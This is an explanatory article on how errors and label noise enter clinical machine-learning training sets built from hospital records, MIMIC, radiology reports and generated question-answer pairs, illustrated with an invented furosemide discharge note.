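# Data quality and label consistency in medical training sets built from hospital records and automatically generated question-answer pairs

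## How clinical training sets are built and where errors enter

A clinical training set is a collection of examples from real patients' care, used to train a machine-learning model for a medical task such as finding a diagnosis in a note or estimating the risk of death. Most examples begin in an electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital file on a patient. Each example usually pairs part of a record with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. A label can be a diagnosis, a score, a marked span of text or a written reply to a question.

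Engineers extract patient records from the hospital's systems, remove the details that identify patients, and attach labels. They often then turn the labelled records into question-answer pairs, check a sample, and train the model. Some projects skip a step or change the order. An error at one step tends to remain uncorrected in later ones, because people who work with de-identified data cannot check it against the patient's chart.

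A single drug dose can serve to follow the route. The note below is invented, as are the patient and the doctor in it.

> *This discharge note is invented.* Daniel Hart, 71, was admitted on 3 March with breathlessness and swollen legs from heart failure. At home he took furosemide 40 mg once a day. He received furosemide by vein for three days, and his weight fell by 4 kg. He was discharged on 8 March, taking furosemide 80 mg by mouth once a day. Dr Lowell will check his kidney function in one week.

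Furosemide is a drug that makes the body shed water. The fact to follow is the dose at discharge, 80 mg once a day.

### What a record contains, and why

The structured part of an electronic health record (EHR) consists of tables with fixed columns for laboratory values, drug orders and billing codes. The rest is free text, such as progress notes, radiology reports and the discharge summary written at the end of a hospital stay. Free text follows few rules, so an abbreviation can have more than one meaning. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2023) gives the example of "pt", which can mean "patient" or "physical therapy".

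Clinicians and coders write records for care, billing and legal protection, not to train models. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians still use free text to communicate with each other, inform patients and document care plans. Trained coders read the signed notes and choose the diagnoses for which the hospital will bill. In interviews for *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, Dutch physicians gave further reasons for keeping records. Some had to log the time they spent per patient to secure funding, and many wanted a defence in case of a complaint. "You do write down a lot just in case," one said. Research was a lower priority for them.

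Papers disagree about how much this harms the data. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* warns that records tied to billing may not describe a person's condition accurately or in detail. *Implications of Data Extraction and Processing of Electronic Health Records* cites studies that found records reliable enough to identify symptoms and diseases without further verification. Both can be right, since a record can be accurate but incomplete. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) looked for ten health measures in the records of 100 patients at a North Carolina hospital. The values in the extracted data almost always matched the patients' charts. But 413 of the 1,000 values were missing, and reviewers who searched the charts for related diagnoses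 could fill in only 45. Such gaps are probably not random, because a test result exists only when a clinician thought the test was worth ordering.

Notes seem to be less reliable than tables of measurements. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, cite estimates that a clinical note written by a person has on average at least one error and four omissions. Mr Hart's doctor, for instance, might write the new dose in the note but forget to update the medication list, which still shows 40 mg. The record then has two different current doses, and anyone who uses it later has to choose between them.

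### Extraction, and the MIMIC database

Hospital data systems are designed for storage and daily care, so someone has to extract the relevant tables and rearrange them. The resulting database that researchers use most is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built from the hospital's records. Researchers can use it after taking a course and signing a data use agreement. Such access is rare for patient data, which explains why so many studies of clinical training data rely on this one hospital. Bardhan and colleagues found that most question-answering data sets for structured records used MIMIC-III, the database's third version.

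Version 3.1 of its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Its companion, MIMIC-IV-Note, adds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports. Every patient in MIMIC-IV passed through the emergency department or an intensive care unit, so the database poorly represents settings such as routine family medicine.

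The MIMIC team chose not to clean the data so that the database would reflect a real hospital, and Johnson and colleagues warn users of implausible values. Rearranging the tables also introduces errors that the hospital never made. The codes that identify some laboratory tests changed by accident in version 3.0, and the team restored them in version 3.1. Before version 2.2, some 713,000 rows of drug administration, about 2.5 percent of the table, had lost the link to their hospital stay. Extraction elsewhere can lose far more. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a comparison of lung cancer records with extracts in a standard exchange format, in which 80 to 100 percent of the extracts lacked biomarker data that the original records contained.

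Doses are easy to get wrong at this point. MIMIC has one table for the drugs clinicians ordered and another for the drugs staff gave, which is filled in as staff scan each unit's barcode. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain that a 200 mg dose given as two 100 mg units takes three rows, one for the whole administration and one for each unit. If Mr Hart took his 80 mg on the last morning as two 40 mg tablets, that would also take three rows. A script that reads only one of the tablet rows would extract 40 mg instead of 80 mg.

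### De-identification

Before sharing a record, a hospital normally has to de-identify it by removing protected health information (PHI), which in US law means health information that identifies a patient. The MIMIC team ran two programs over the notes, one built on rules and one a neural network, and replaced whatever either of them flagged with three underscores. Some other projects instead insert a surrogate, a realistic false name or date. In its tables, the MIMIC team shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the time between measurements.

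Deleting whatever either program flags removes more identifiers but also produces more false alarms. Suppose one program mistakes the "80" in the invented note for part of an address. The sentence becomes "Discharged on furosemide ___ mg", and the only dose left in the text is the 40 mg that Mr Hart took before he fell ill.

### Three sources of labels

The easiest label to obtain is a field the record already contains. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built about 3.8 million training examples from MIMIC-IV this way in *EHR-R1*. They sorted each patient's events by time, cut the sequence, and used what came after the cut as the answer, such as the diagnoses in the next entry or whether the patient died within a set period. The method needs exact times, but MIMIC has none for billed diagnoses, so the team placed them one minute before discharge. Procedures have only a date, so the team placed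 them one second before midnight. The order of some events in the training data therefore depends on times the team assigned.

Human annotators are slower but can judge things that have no field in the record. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check all 12,999 sentences in 450 machine-written consultation notes against the consultation transcripts. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience resolved their disagreements, a step called adjudication. The kappa statistic measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. The time required limits this kind of work. The chart review by Lotspeich and colleagues took 100 hours for 100 patients, and they call its result an "alloyed" gold standard, meaning that it is presumably better than the extracted data but still imperfect.

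Software can do the annotators' work. Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023), in *Medication Extraction Labels for MIMIC-IV-Note Clinical Database*, used Google's language model PaLM 2 to mark the drugs in 600 discharge summaries, along with each drug's dose, frequency, duration, route and reason. Their method had earlier done about as well as an average annotator on an older data set with human labels. The MIMIC data use agreement limits the choice of model because it forbids sending the data to third parties. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) restates this rule and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines.

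The reference label is the label that a project treats as correct, whatever its source. A hurried annotator or a program might mark the first dose after the word "furosemide". The reference label for Mr Hart's discharge dose would then be 40 mg.

### Measuring wrong labels

Wrong labels in a data set are called label noise, which can be random or systematic. For example, a set of 1,000 dose labels, one per patient, might contain 50 errors. The noise is random if the errors are typing slips, scattered over all patients and too high as often as too low. It is systematic if 100 of the patients had their dose changed during the stay and all 50 errors give the old dose for patients in that group. The overall error rate is 5 percent in both cases, but with systematic noise half the labels for patients whose dose changed are wrong.

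Researchers mostly use precision, recall and F1 to compare labels or a model's answers with a reference. Suppose a note contains ten doses according to the reference, and a program flags eight items as doses, six of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct (6/8, or 75%), and recall is the share of the reference doses that the program found (6/10, or 60%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 67%.

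- Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 6/8, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of right items that the program flagged: 6/10, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): here 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

All three figures depend on the reference. If the annotator overlooked an eleventh dose, and one of the program's two "false" items was that dose, the program found seven of eleven doses. Its true precision would be 0.88 and its true recall 0.64, so the annotator's mistake would have made the published figures too low.

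### Question-answer pairs and checks

Developers who want a model to answer questions about a record need question-answer pairs to train it on. The established way to generate these pairs is to fill in templates. Bardhan and colleagues describe how emrQA, a set of about 456,000 pairs, reused labels that clinical experts had made for other tasks. Where an expert had linked nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg, the template "What is the dosage of |medication|?" became a question about nitroglycerin, with "40mg" as the answer. More recently, developers have begun using language models to write the pairs.

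The same template applied to the invented note produces "What is the dosage of furosemide?" Both 40 mg and 80 mg are correct, one for before admission and the other for after, but the template has no slot for time. The question-answer pair will contain whichever dose is read first from the label file.

Checks at the end of the process can miss wrong labels. Liao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add written chains of reasoning to about 300,000 of their examples. Medical experts rated 100 of these chains and gave them more than 4 points out of 5 on average. But the scale measured how fully the reasoning supported the label, not whether the label was right, so a persuasive explanation for a wrong dose would get full marks. MIMIC's automated tests have a similar limitation. One of them requires at least 99 percent of intensive care stays to have a billed diagnosis, but it doesn't check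 whether the diagnosis is correct.

### Three uses in training

The effect of a wrong label depends on how developers use the data. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of training a medical language model.

In continued pretraining, developers train a general model further on large amounts of medical text to predict each next word. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) lists the MIMIC-III notes among the texts used for this. In October 2026 PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC, released a version of all MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV notes rephrased by language models. Ordinary pretraining has no separate labels, because the words to be predicted come from the text itself. Errors in a label file therefore have no effect, but the model learns to predict a wrong dose if it appears in a note. The line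 between this and training on labeled answers is not always clear. Liao and colleagues, for example, trained on record and answer together in their first stage because this worked better than training on the answers alone.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which here are questions with their answers. Each training step makes the model more likely to give the reference answer for an example. If the reference answer for Mr Hart is 40 mg, training makes the model more likely to answer "40 mg" even though his note clearly records a discharge dose of 80 mg.

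In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, a checker assigns each one a reward by comparing it with the reference label, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies wrong annotations and faulty checkers as two sources of error in the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also treats noise in labels, whether people or models made them, as a direct cause of noise in the reward.

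Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a patient's correct dose is 80 mg, but the reference answer is 40 mg, and only answers that match the reference earn 1 point. If the model answers 80 mg six times and 40 mg twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two wrong answers each get a weight of about +1.73 and the six correct ones about −0.58, so training pushes the model away from the correct dose. If all eight answers had been 80 mg, every reward and weight would have been 0, and the wrong label would have done no harm.

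In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. They call a reward error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that reward wrong answers the model can learn to produce are more dangerous, and can stall training or make it collapse.

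The 1,000 dose labels above show how systematic noise can reward a wrong habit as much as the correct one. With this noise, a model that always gives the current dose matches 950 labels: all 900 for patients whose dose never changed, and 50 of the other 100. A model that always gives the old dose also matches 950, so both earn the same reward. If the 50 errors were scattered at random, the first model would still match 950 labels, but the second would match only about 855.

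## Labels and reference texts taken from hospital records

Labels taken directly from hospital records take little effort to collect, but their error rate is hard to measure because that requires a second, more accurate source on the same patients.

### Diagnosis codes and drop-down fields

Diagnosis codes come from a standard catalogue, usually the International Classification of Diseases. To make labels from them, researchers list the codes that count as the disease, and a program marks every patient whose record contains one of those codes. The labels therefore depend heavily on which codes are listed. Lotspeich and colleagues found 413 of 1,000 health measures missing and tried to fill the gaps with codes. If a patient had no hemoglobin A1c result (a measure of long-term blood sugar) but had a code for diabetes, their program counted the missing result as unhealthy.

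The program searched code descriptions for 20 terms chosen by clinicians. These matched 1,234 codes, and some of the matches were poor. "Diabetes" also matched diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. "Infection", a stand-in for a marker of inflammation, matched both sepsis and infections of the upper airways. The team then used a language model to expand the list. Two clinicians reviewed the 275 matching codes that occurred in the patients' records, and 243 were accepted by at least one of them.

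With the reviewed list, the program filled 45 of the 413 gaps, as many as the human chart reviewers had. All 45 values were unhealthy. A diagnosis can imply an abnormal result, but a missing diagnosis implies very little, because the patient may be healthy or nobody may have entered the code. Any negative label taken from codes has this weakness.

Germaine (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, could count the errors for gestational diabetes because the Coombe Hospital in Dublin recorded the diagnosis twice. Midwives there enter it by picking "diabetes developed during pregnancy" from a drop-down list, which is the only structured place for it in the hospital's old system. The diabetes team kept its own database and added a patient once the laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis with a glucose tolerance test. The study treated the team's database as correct and compared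 it with the drop-down field in 37,651 records from 2018 to 2022.

| | In the diabetes team's database | Not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in the record | 3,388 (true positives) | 771 (false positives) |
| No diabetes in the record | 564 (false negatives) | 32,928 (true negatives) |

The record lists 4,159 women as having diabetes. Of these, 3,388 really had it and 771 did not, so precision is about 81 percent. The team's database has 3,952 women with diabetes, including 564 not recorded as having it, so recall is about 86 percent. Kappa is 0.82, which most researchers would call very good agreement.

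Checking only accuracy or overall rates would have made the field look better than it is. Its accuracy is 96 percent, but recording "no diabetes" for every woman would give almost 90 percent, because the disease is uncommon. The overall rates nearly match, at 11 percent in the record and 10.5 percent in the database. False positives and false negatives largely cancel out, so comparing these rates would miss most of the 1,335 wrong labels.

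Precision fell to 70 percent in 2020 and was 89 percent in 2021. The pandemic had disrupted screening, and new guidance replaced the two-hour glucose tolerance test with shorter ones. The study acknowledges that its reference, the diabetes team's database, is imperfect. The database depended on the two-hour test, so some of the 2020 "false positives" may have been women who did have diabetes.

Hospital records are more accurate for some diagnoses than for others. Germaine cites an Irish study of miscarriage with a kappa of 0.92, and a European review in which fewer than 66 percent of heart failure diagnoses appeared in the records. An error rate measured for one disease in one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another disease or hospital.

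### Wrong diagnoses in the training set and in the test set

The Dublin study then trained models to predict gestational diabetes from data available to the hospital by the twelfth week of pregnancy. It excluded data from 2020 and scored the models by area under the curve (AUC) and average precision. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen woman who developed diabetes above a randomly chosen woman who did not. Average precision averages the share of flagged women who have the disease as the model flags more women, starting with those at highest predicted risk. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.12, the share of women in the data with gestational diabetes.

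| Labels used in training | Labels used in testing | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the record | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | From the record | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Label errors in the training set made no visible difference to this logistic regression model and very little to three others. Germaine attributes this to the small number of errors, about 3.5 percent of all records. The same errors in the test set lowered the measured average precision by 0.055, although the model was unchanged. A developer who had only the drop-down field would have trained an equally good model but underestimated its performance.

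The study counted a record as "validated" when the two sources agreed, and it dropped disputed records instead of correcting them. The validated test set therefore includes none of the women about whom the midwives and the diabetes team disagreed. If those women were also harder to predict, part of the gap between 0.450 and 0.395 comes from the patients and not from the labels.

The study then deliberately changed up to 90 percent of the positive training labels to negative and up to 90 percent of the negative ones to positive, in combinations that gave 100 models. Both scores fell gradually as the errors increased, and false positives lowered them more than false negatives did. Part of this difference is probably due to group size, because the validated data have 3,188 women with diabetes and 24,373 without. Changing 10 percent of the positive labels makes about 319 of them wrong, while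 changing 10 percent of the negative labels makes about 2,437 wrong. After the second change, more than 40 percent of the women labelled as having diabetes would not have it.

Adding false positive labels to the test set steadily lowered the AUC, but average precision first fell and then rose. It rose only because, once most of the healthy women carried a positive label, almost anyone the model flagged counted as correct. All these label changes were random, but real errors often follow a pattern, as the figures for 2020 suggest. A later section covers how that difference affects a model.

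### Contradictions inside one record

Few hospitals keep a second database like the Coombe's, but researchers can compare one part of a record with another. In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this with 105 notes from MIMIC-III. They chose MIMIC-III over MIMIC-IV partly because redaction removed all the dates from the newer notes.

Annotators took each measurement, drug or other event in a note and looked for it in 13 tables of up to 330 million rows each. They first found the name the tables used for it, since a doctor may write "white count" where the table has "white blood cells". Then they wrote a database query with the value, unit and time from the note. If the query found nothing, they removed its conditions one at a time until they could see which had failed.

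Annotators labelled an item inconsistent if even one detail in the note did not match the table. For example, if a patient's note lists furosemide 80 mg and the prescription table lists 40 mg, the item is inconsistent, and the annotators do not have to decide which dose is wrong. Kwon and colleagues designed the labels this way because notes and tables can both contain errors. An exact time in the note had to match the table exactly. For a phrase such as "shortly after discharge", the annotators accepted a day on either side, and for an undated item in a discharge summary, they searched the whole stay.

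| Type of note | Notes | Items checked | Inconsistent items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 38 | 1,908 | 727 | 38% |
| Physician note | 33 | 1,530 | 300 | 20% |
| Nursing note | 34 | 663 | 141 | 21% |
| All | 105 | 4,101 | 1,168 | 28% |

Discharge summaries had the worst results, perhaps because doctors write them at the end of a stay, from memory or older notes, while nurses and physicians write the other notes as events happen. This is a problem for training sets built from MIMIC-IV-Note, which has no physician or nursing notes.

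The 28 percent figure overstates the problem, though. About 56 percent of the discrepancies concern time, and 58 percent of those, or about a third of all discrepancies, are differences of exactly one hour, which may come from the hospital's software. A one-hour difference rarely matters for a dose or a diagnosis, but it could matter for data like those of Liao and colleagues, who built their training examples from the order of events. Kwon and colleagues point out that preparing MIMIC for release may also have created contradictions that are not in the hospital's own files. Even so, over a third of the inconsistencies were in the laboratory results table and 18 percent were in the drug tables, which are both common sources of labels.

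Annotators cannot check a whole database this way, so the team built CheckEHR, which uses a language model to do the comparison in eight steps. The model divides the note into passages, picks out the items to check, identifies how each is dated and chooses the relevant tables. It then rewrites the note's information about each item as a table row and checks the row for details that aren't in the note, such as an added unit. Finally, it adjusts the format and writes the query.

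With GPT-3.5 and a few worked examples, CheckEHR correctly classified 61 percent of the items that the annotators had labelled. Of all the items it picked out, it classified 49 percent correctly. For GPT-3.5 without the eight steps, the figures were 10 and 9 percent respectively. The largest difficulty was picking out the right items. On a quarter of the data, the share of labelled items classified correctly rose to 76 percent when the researchers supplied the items, and to 93 percent when they also supplied the times, tables and finished rows. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so these figures are more useful for locating the difficulty than for predicting how well a current checker would do.

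### Data sets of unknown origin

Both methods need a record to go back to, but some published models depend on data that nobody can trace to a hospital. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular data sets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where users share data. They checked the data sets against nine items on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. According to QUT (2026), Gibson's university, the data sets met none of the nine. Nothing showed when, where, why or how the data were collected.

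Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that built prediction models on the two data sets. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models.

The data themselves were suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real records have gaps. Authors who named a source for the stroke data gave different ones, including clinics in Bangladesh and the consultancy McKinsey. One author defended a paper by listing 25 others that had used the same data, but the journal later retracted the paper. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles.

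A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe where their data come from, and that synthetic data are legitimate there but not meant "as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". That is reasonable for a site for practising data analysis, but readers of the 125 studies still cannot tell whether the patients existed. If the patients did not exist, their labels cannot be right or wrong. Nobody yet knows how common the problem is, but Gibson says in The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* that his team is now studying how many prediction models use data of unknown origin.

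### Software that reads radiology reports

Radiologists describe what they see in sentences, which have to be turned into labels for a training set of X-rays. For large collections, software has mostly done this. The best-known program is the CheXpert labeller, released in 2019 with a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) describes its three stages. Using rules written by experts, the program finds the mentions of a finding, classifies each one, and combines them into a single label. Much of the difficulty is in the classifying, because radiologists spend a good part of a report ruling things out.

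*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example from MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray companion to MIMIC. A patient with a history of lymphoma had a fever, and the doctors wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the labeller marked pneumonia as present.

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares a newer method with a simple program that searches for a keyword such as "effusion" and then looks for words of negation or doubt within 50 characters on either side. Consider the invented report "No pneumothorax. Small left effusion." If the program ignored the full stop, it would record the effusion as absent, because "No" is within 50 characters of "effusion". A shorter window would avoid this mistake but miss a "no" at the start of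 a long list of findings.

Doubt is harder to label than negation because there is no agreed label for it. If a radiologist writes "cannot exclude effusion", CheXpert gives the finding a separate value for uncertain. Rafferty and Rajan report that ChestX-ray14, another large collection, often reduced such cases to yes or no. A model trained on both collections would learn different answers to the same sentence. The rules also miss doubt that a radiologist implies without an explicit marker such as "possibly".

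Newer labeling programs can make the same errors as older ones. CheXpert++, a neural network, agrees with the CheXpert rules about 99.8 percent of the time, so it must repeat nearly all their mistakes. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) still used CheXpert-style rules to extract its training labels.

General language models are now taking over the task of labeling reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. They told the model to treat suspected findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent, and to infer nothing from general medical knowledge.

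The new labels matched the existing ones in 96.4 percent of cases. About 16,000 of the 439,812 labels differed, and nearly a third of these concerned one abnormality, lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), for which agreement was 79.4 percent and kappa only 0.31. Some reports mentioned lymph nodes a few millimetres across, which are usually harmless but were labelled as disease in the existing set. Other reports used the abbreviation "LAP". The category had no clear definition of how large a node must be, a problem that better software cannot solve.

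Radiologists then reviewed samples of the disputes. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases for lymphadenopathy, the worst category, and in 72 of 97 for the other abnormalities. These counts exclude a few cases in which both labels were acceptable. Because the existing label was right in about a quarter of the disputes over the other abnormalities, replacing all the existing labels with the model's would introduce new errors, though it would remove more old ones. The improvement was modest on 100 randomly chosen reports, where the average F1 was 93.8 percent for the existing labels, 95.1 for GPT-5.4 and 96.0 for a majority vote among GPT-5.4, its smaller version and DeepSeek V3.2.

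High overall agreement can also be misleading because many reports are normal or nearly so, and two labellers easily agree that nothing is there. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, two labellers, one of them a Mistral language model, agreed on all nine findings in 74.8 percent of reports. They did so in only 53.7 percent of the 914 reports with at least one affirmed or hedged finding, and a model has to learn what disease looks like from these reports.

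### Findings that reports leave out

Even if every report were read perfectly, some image labels taken from the reports would be wrong, because radiologists do not write down everything they can see. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists annotate 2,160 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR using both the images and the reports. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies. Only 14 of those were positive for an enlarged heart in the public labels, counting uncertain findings as present.

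In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the reports did not mention an enlarged heart. They explicitly denied one in the other 55, so misread negations had almost no part in these errors. A radiologist who has to answer an urgent question about a patient's lungs may well omit that the heart has been enlarged for years. The software treated an unmentioned enlarged heart as "absent" or applied the label "No Finding", which 979 of the missed cases carried.

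The figure of 14 in 1,080 should not be generalized to all of MIMIC-CXR, because the researchers left out portable X-rays and patients who went to intensive care. More importantly, 1,998 of the 2,160 studies had the label "No Finding", so the sample contains very few reports in which a radiologist mentioned the heart. The design also mostly explains a result the researchers stress, that nearly half of the "No Finding" studies showed an enlarged heart. They had matched cases with controls, so half of all the studies showed an enlarged heart. The audit does establish the cause of the errors. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs (kappa 0.32) and partial lung collapse (0.12) than for the heart (0.01), but still low.

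*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found a milder mismatch between labels from images and labels from reports. People who looked at the images and resolved their disagreements found fluid around the lungs in 136 of 650 cases, while two people who read only the reports found it in 92 and 93. The image readers found a collapsed lung in 4 cases and the report readers in 7 and 8, possibly because the radiologists who wrote the reports had earlier images or knew the patient's history.

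Whether a label is wrong depends on the model's input. "Enlarged heart: not mentioned" is a correct label for a model that reads reports. If the label is changed to "absent" and attached to the image, a model trained on it learns that a visibly large heart is normal. The error is systematic because it follows from what radiologists consider worth writing down. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the public labels because those labels gave almost no positive cases in their sample.

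### Doctors' own text as the training answer

The same mismatch between input and answer arises when the answer is a whole text. Hospitals give patients a plain-language summary at discharge, and MIMIC-IV-Note has many thousands of these. Each comes with a medical account of the same stay, so a developer can train a model to write the summary from that account.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, checked how well doctor-written patient summaries matched the input text, the "brief hospital course" section in which doctors describe the stay for other doctors. Two sixth-year German medical students compared 100 summaries with this section and marked every statement about the patient that the brief hospital course did not support. They allowed general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed".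 The students worked separately and then settled their differences in discussion.

The students marked 286 statements, almost three per summary. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course. The other 271 had no support in it, including 52 medical conditions and 35 statements about time. The paper's term for all of them, "hallucinations", fits badly because most were probably true. The doctor had met the patient and could read the whole chart, while the students had only one section of one note. A doctor may also mention something that no one documented, or a change made just before the patient left. Hegselmann and colleagues say that such statements usually should not count as errors, and that the short input probably inflated their number.

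The distinction makes no difference to a model in training. Suppose Mr Hart's summary tells him to take furosemide 80 mg, but the model's only input is a paragraph that mentions a "water tablet" and no dose. The dose is correct, but the model cannot get it from the input. Training on many such pairs rewards the model for supplying a plausible dose whenever a summary would normally have one. The paper reports an example in which a model trained on the original summaries told an invented patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, although nothing in the input supported that dose.

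To measure the effect, the researchers removed or replaced all the marked statements by hand. They fine-tuned one copy of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, but prompted it with five original examples, five cleaned examples, or none. Each version then wrote summaries for the same 20 patients, and the students checked them without knowing which model had written each one.

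| Model and examples | Unsupported statements per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning 100 examples cut Llama 2's unsupported statements by 40 percent without making the summaries meaningfully shorter or causing them to omit more key facts. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, but single unsupported words, such as "mild" before "pneumonia", fell only from 11 to 10.

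GPT-4's results suggest that giving it five ordinary doctor-written examples is worse than giving it none. But with only 20 summaries per version, 0.70 and 0.45 correspond to just 14 and 9 statements, and the paper calls the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal for GPT-4. The Llama 2 result is firmer, but it still comes from 20 patients, one hospital and, as reported, one training run per data set. Both models are also long out of date. A current model that already makes very few unsupported statements has less room to improve with clean examples, and bad examples might make it worse.

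Doctor-written summaries also cause problems in testing. The researchers also trained LED, an older and much smaller model, on about 80,000 of the original pairs. LED came first on most of the automatic scores, which measure how closely a text resembles the doctor's version. But when the students rated summaries by hand, GPT-4 was clearly better on every criterion, including consistency with the input. LED had learned to write like the MIMIC doctors, including their unsupported statements, and this raised its automatic scores. The flawed references therefore made the better model look worse, as they did in Dublin.

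Cleaning by hand is slow. Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 doctor-written summaries and 6 hours reaching agreement, plus another 20 and 4 hours on the 100 generated ones. That makes 60 hours each, although the paper's introduction gives 70. At 18 minutes per summary, one person would need about 30,000 hours to mark all 100,175 pairs in the team's data set. The students also missed some statements. They finally agreed on an average of 2.86 per doctor-written summary, but both had independently marked only 1.55 of these.

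Software could not replace the students' marking at the time. A program that looked for medical terms present in the summary but absent from the input reached an F1 of about 10 percent on the doctor-written texts. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 20 percent. The students had accepted about four in five of the passages GPT-4 flagged, and it missed about four in five of the passages they had marked.

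## Disagreement among the clinicians who label the data

Clinicians who label records have to settle many differences, as did the two students who marked the discharge summaries. A training set usually keeps one label per item, so someone has to choose between conflicting answers. The best way to choose depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Why clinicians disagree

Some disagreements come from slips, such as overlooking a word. Others arise because the instructions are unclear, the annotators lack information or draw the line between mild and severe in different places, or the question has no single right answer.

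Polepalli Ramesh, Belknap and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information*, had a physician and a linguist separately mark drugs, doses and adverse events (harm caused by a drug) in 122 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. The two disagreed on 2,955 words. In 80 percent of these, one had marked a word that the other had not. In 14 percent they disagreed on where a phrase began or ended, and in 6 percent they put the same words in different categories.

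The annotators left some words unmarked by mistake. The linguist, for instance, failed to mark "normal saline" as a drug. They left others unmarked because the instructions had gaps. The two annotators never agreed on whether oxygen counts as a drug, although one more line in the guideline could have settled it.

One report described a patient who had died, presumably of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. A linguist labelled the shock as the adverse event. A physician argued that the death was the adverse event and the shock only its cause, and put the shock under "other signs, symptoms and diseases". A second physician, who broke ties, sided with the linguist. They disagreed because the guideline defined an adverse event as harm directly caused by the drug, without specifying which harm to mark when one leads to another. "Death" appeared in both categories across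 the data set, and such ambiguous terms accounted for 15 of 100 errors that the researchers examined in a program trained on the labels.

Clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia graded the side effects of chemotherapy from children's notes. Thornton, Daniali and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Symptomatic Adverse Events in Pediatric Oncology*, report that agreement was low at first, partly because the labelling tool showed the note without the rest of the record. To judge how bad a child's nausea was, a clinician would normally check which extra drugs the child had needed, but the note did not always include this information.

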